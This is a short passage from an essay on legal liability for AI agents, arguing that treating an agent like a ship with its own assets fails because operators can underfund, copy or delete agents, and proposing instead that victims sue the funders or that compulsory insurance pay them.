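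But a ship is worth something, whereas an agent owns only what somebody gives it. An operator could put a few dollars in its account, profit from its work and leave it liable for any harm, much as people already misuse companies with no assets. Taking the agent's money would affect the operator's behaviour only if the operator bore the loss. It would also be hard to say which program is the defendant, since an operator can copy an agent, switch its model or delete it and start another with the same persona file. Preventing these evasions would require identifying the people who fund and control the agent, and a victim could then sue them directly. Compulsory insurance would also pay victims without making the agent a legal person, as it does for car accidents.
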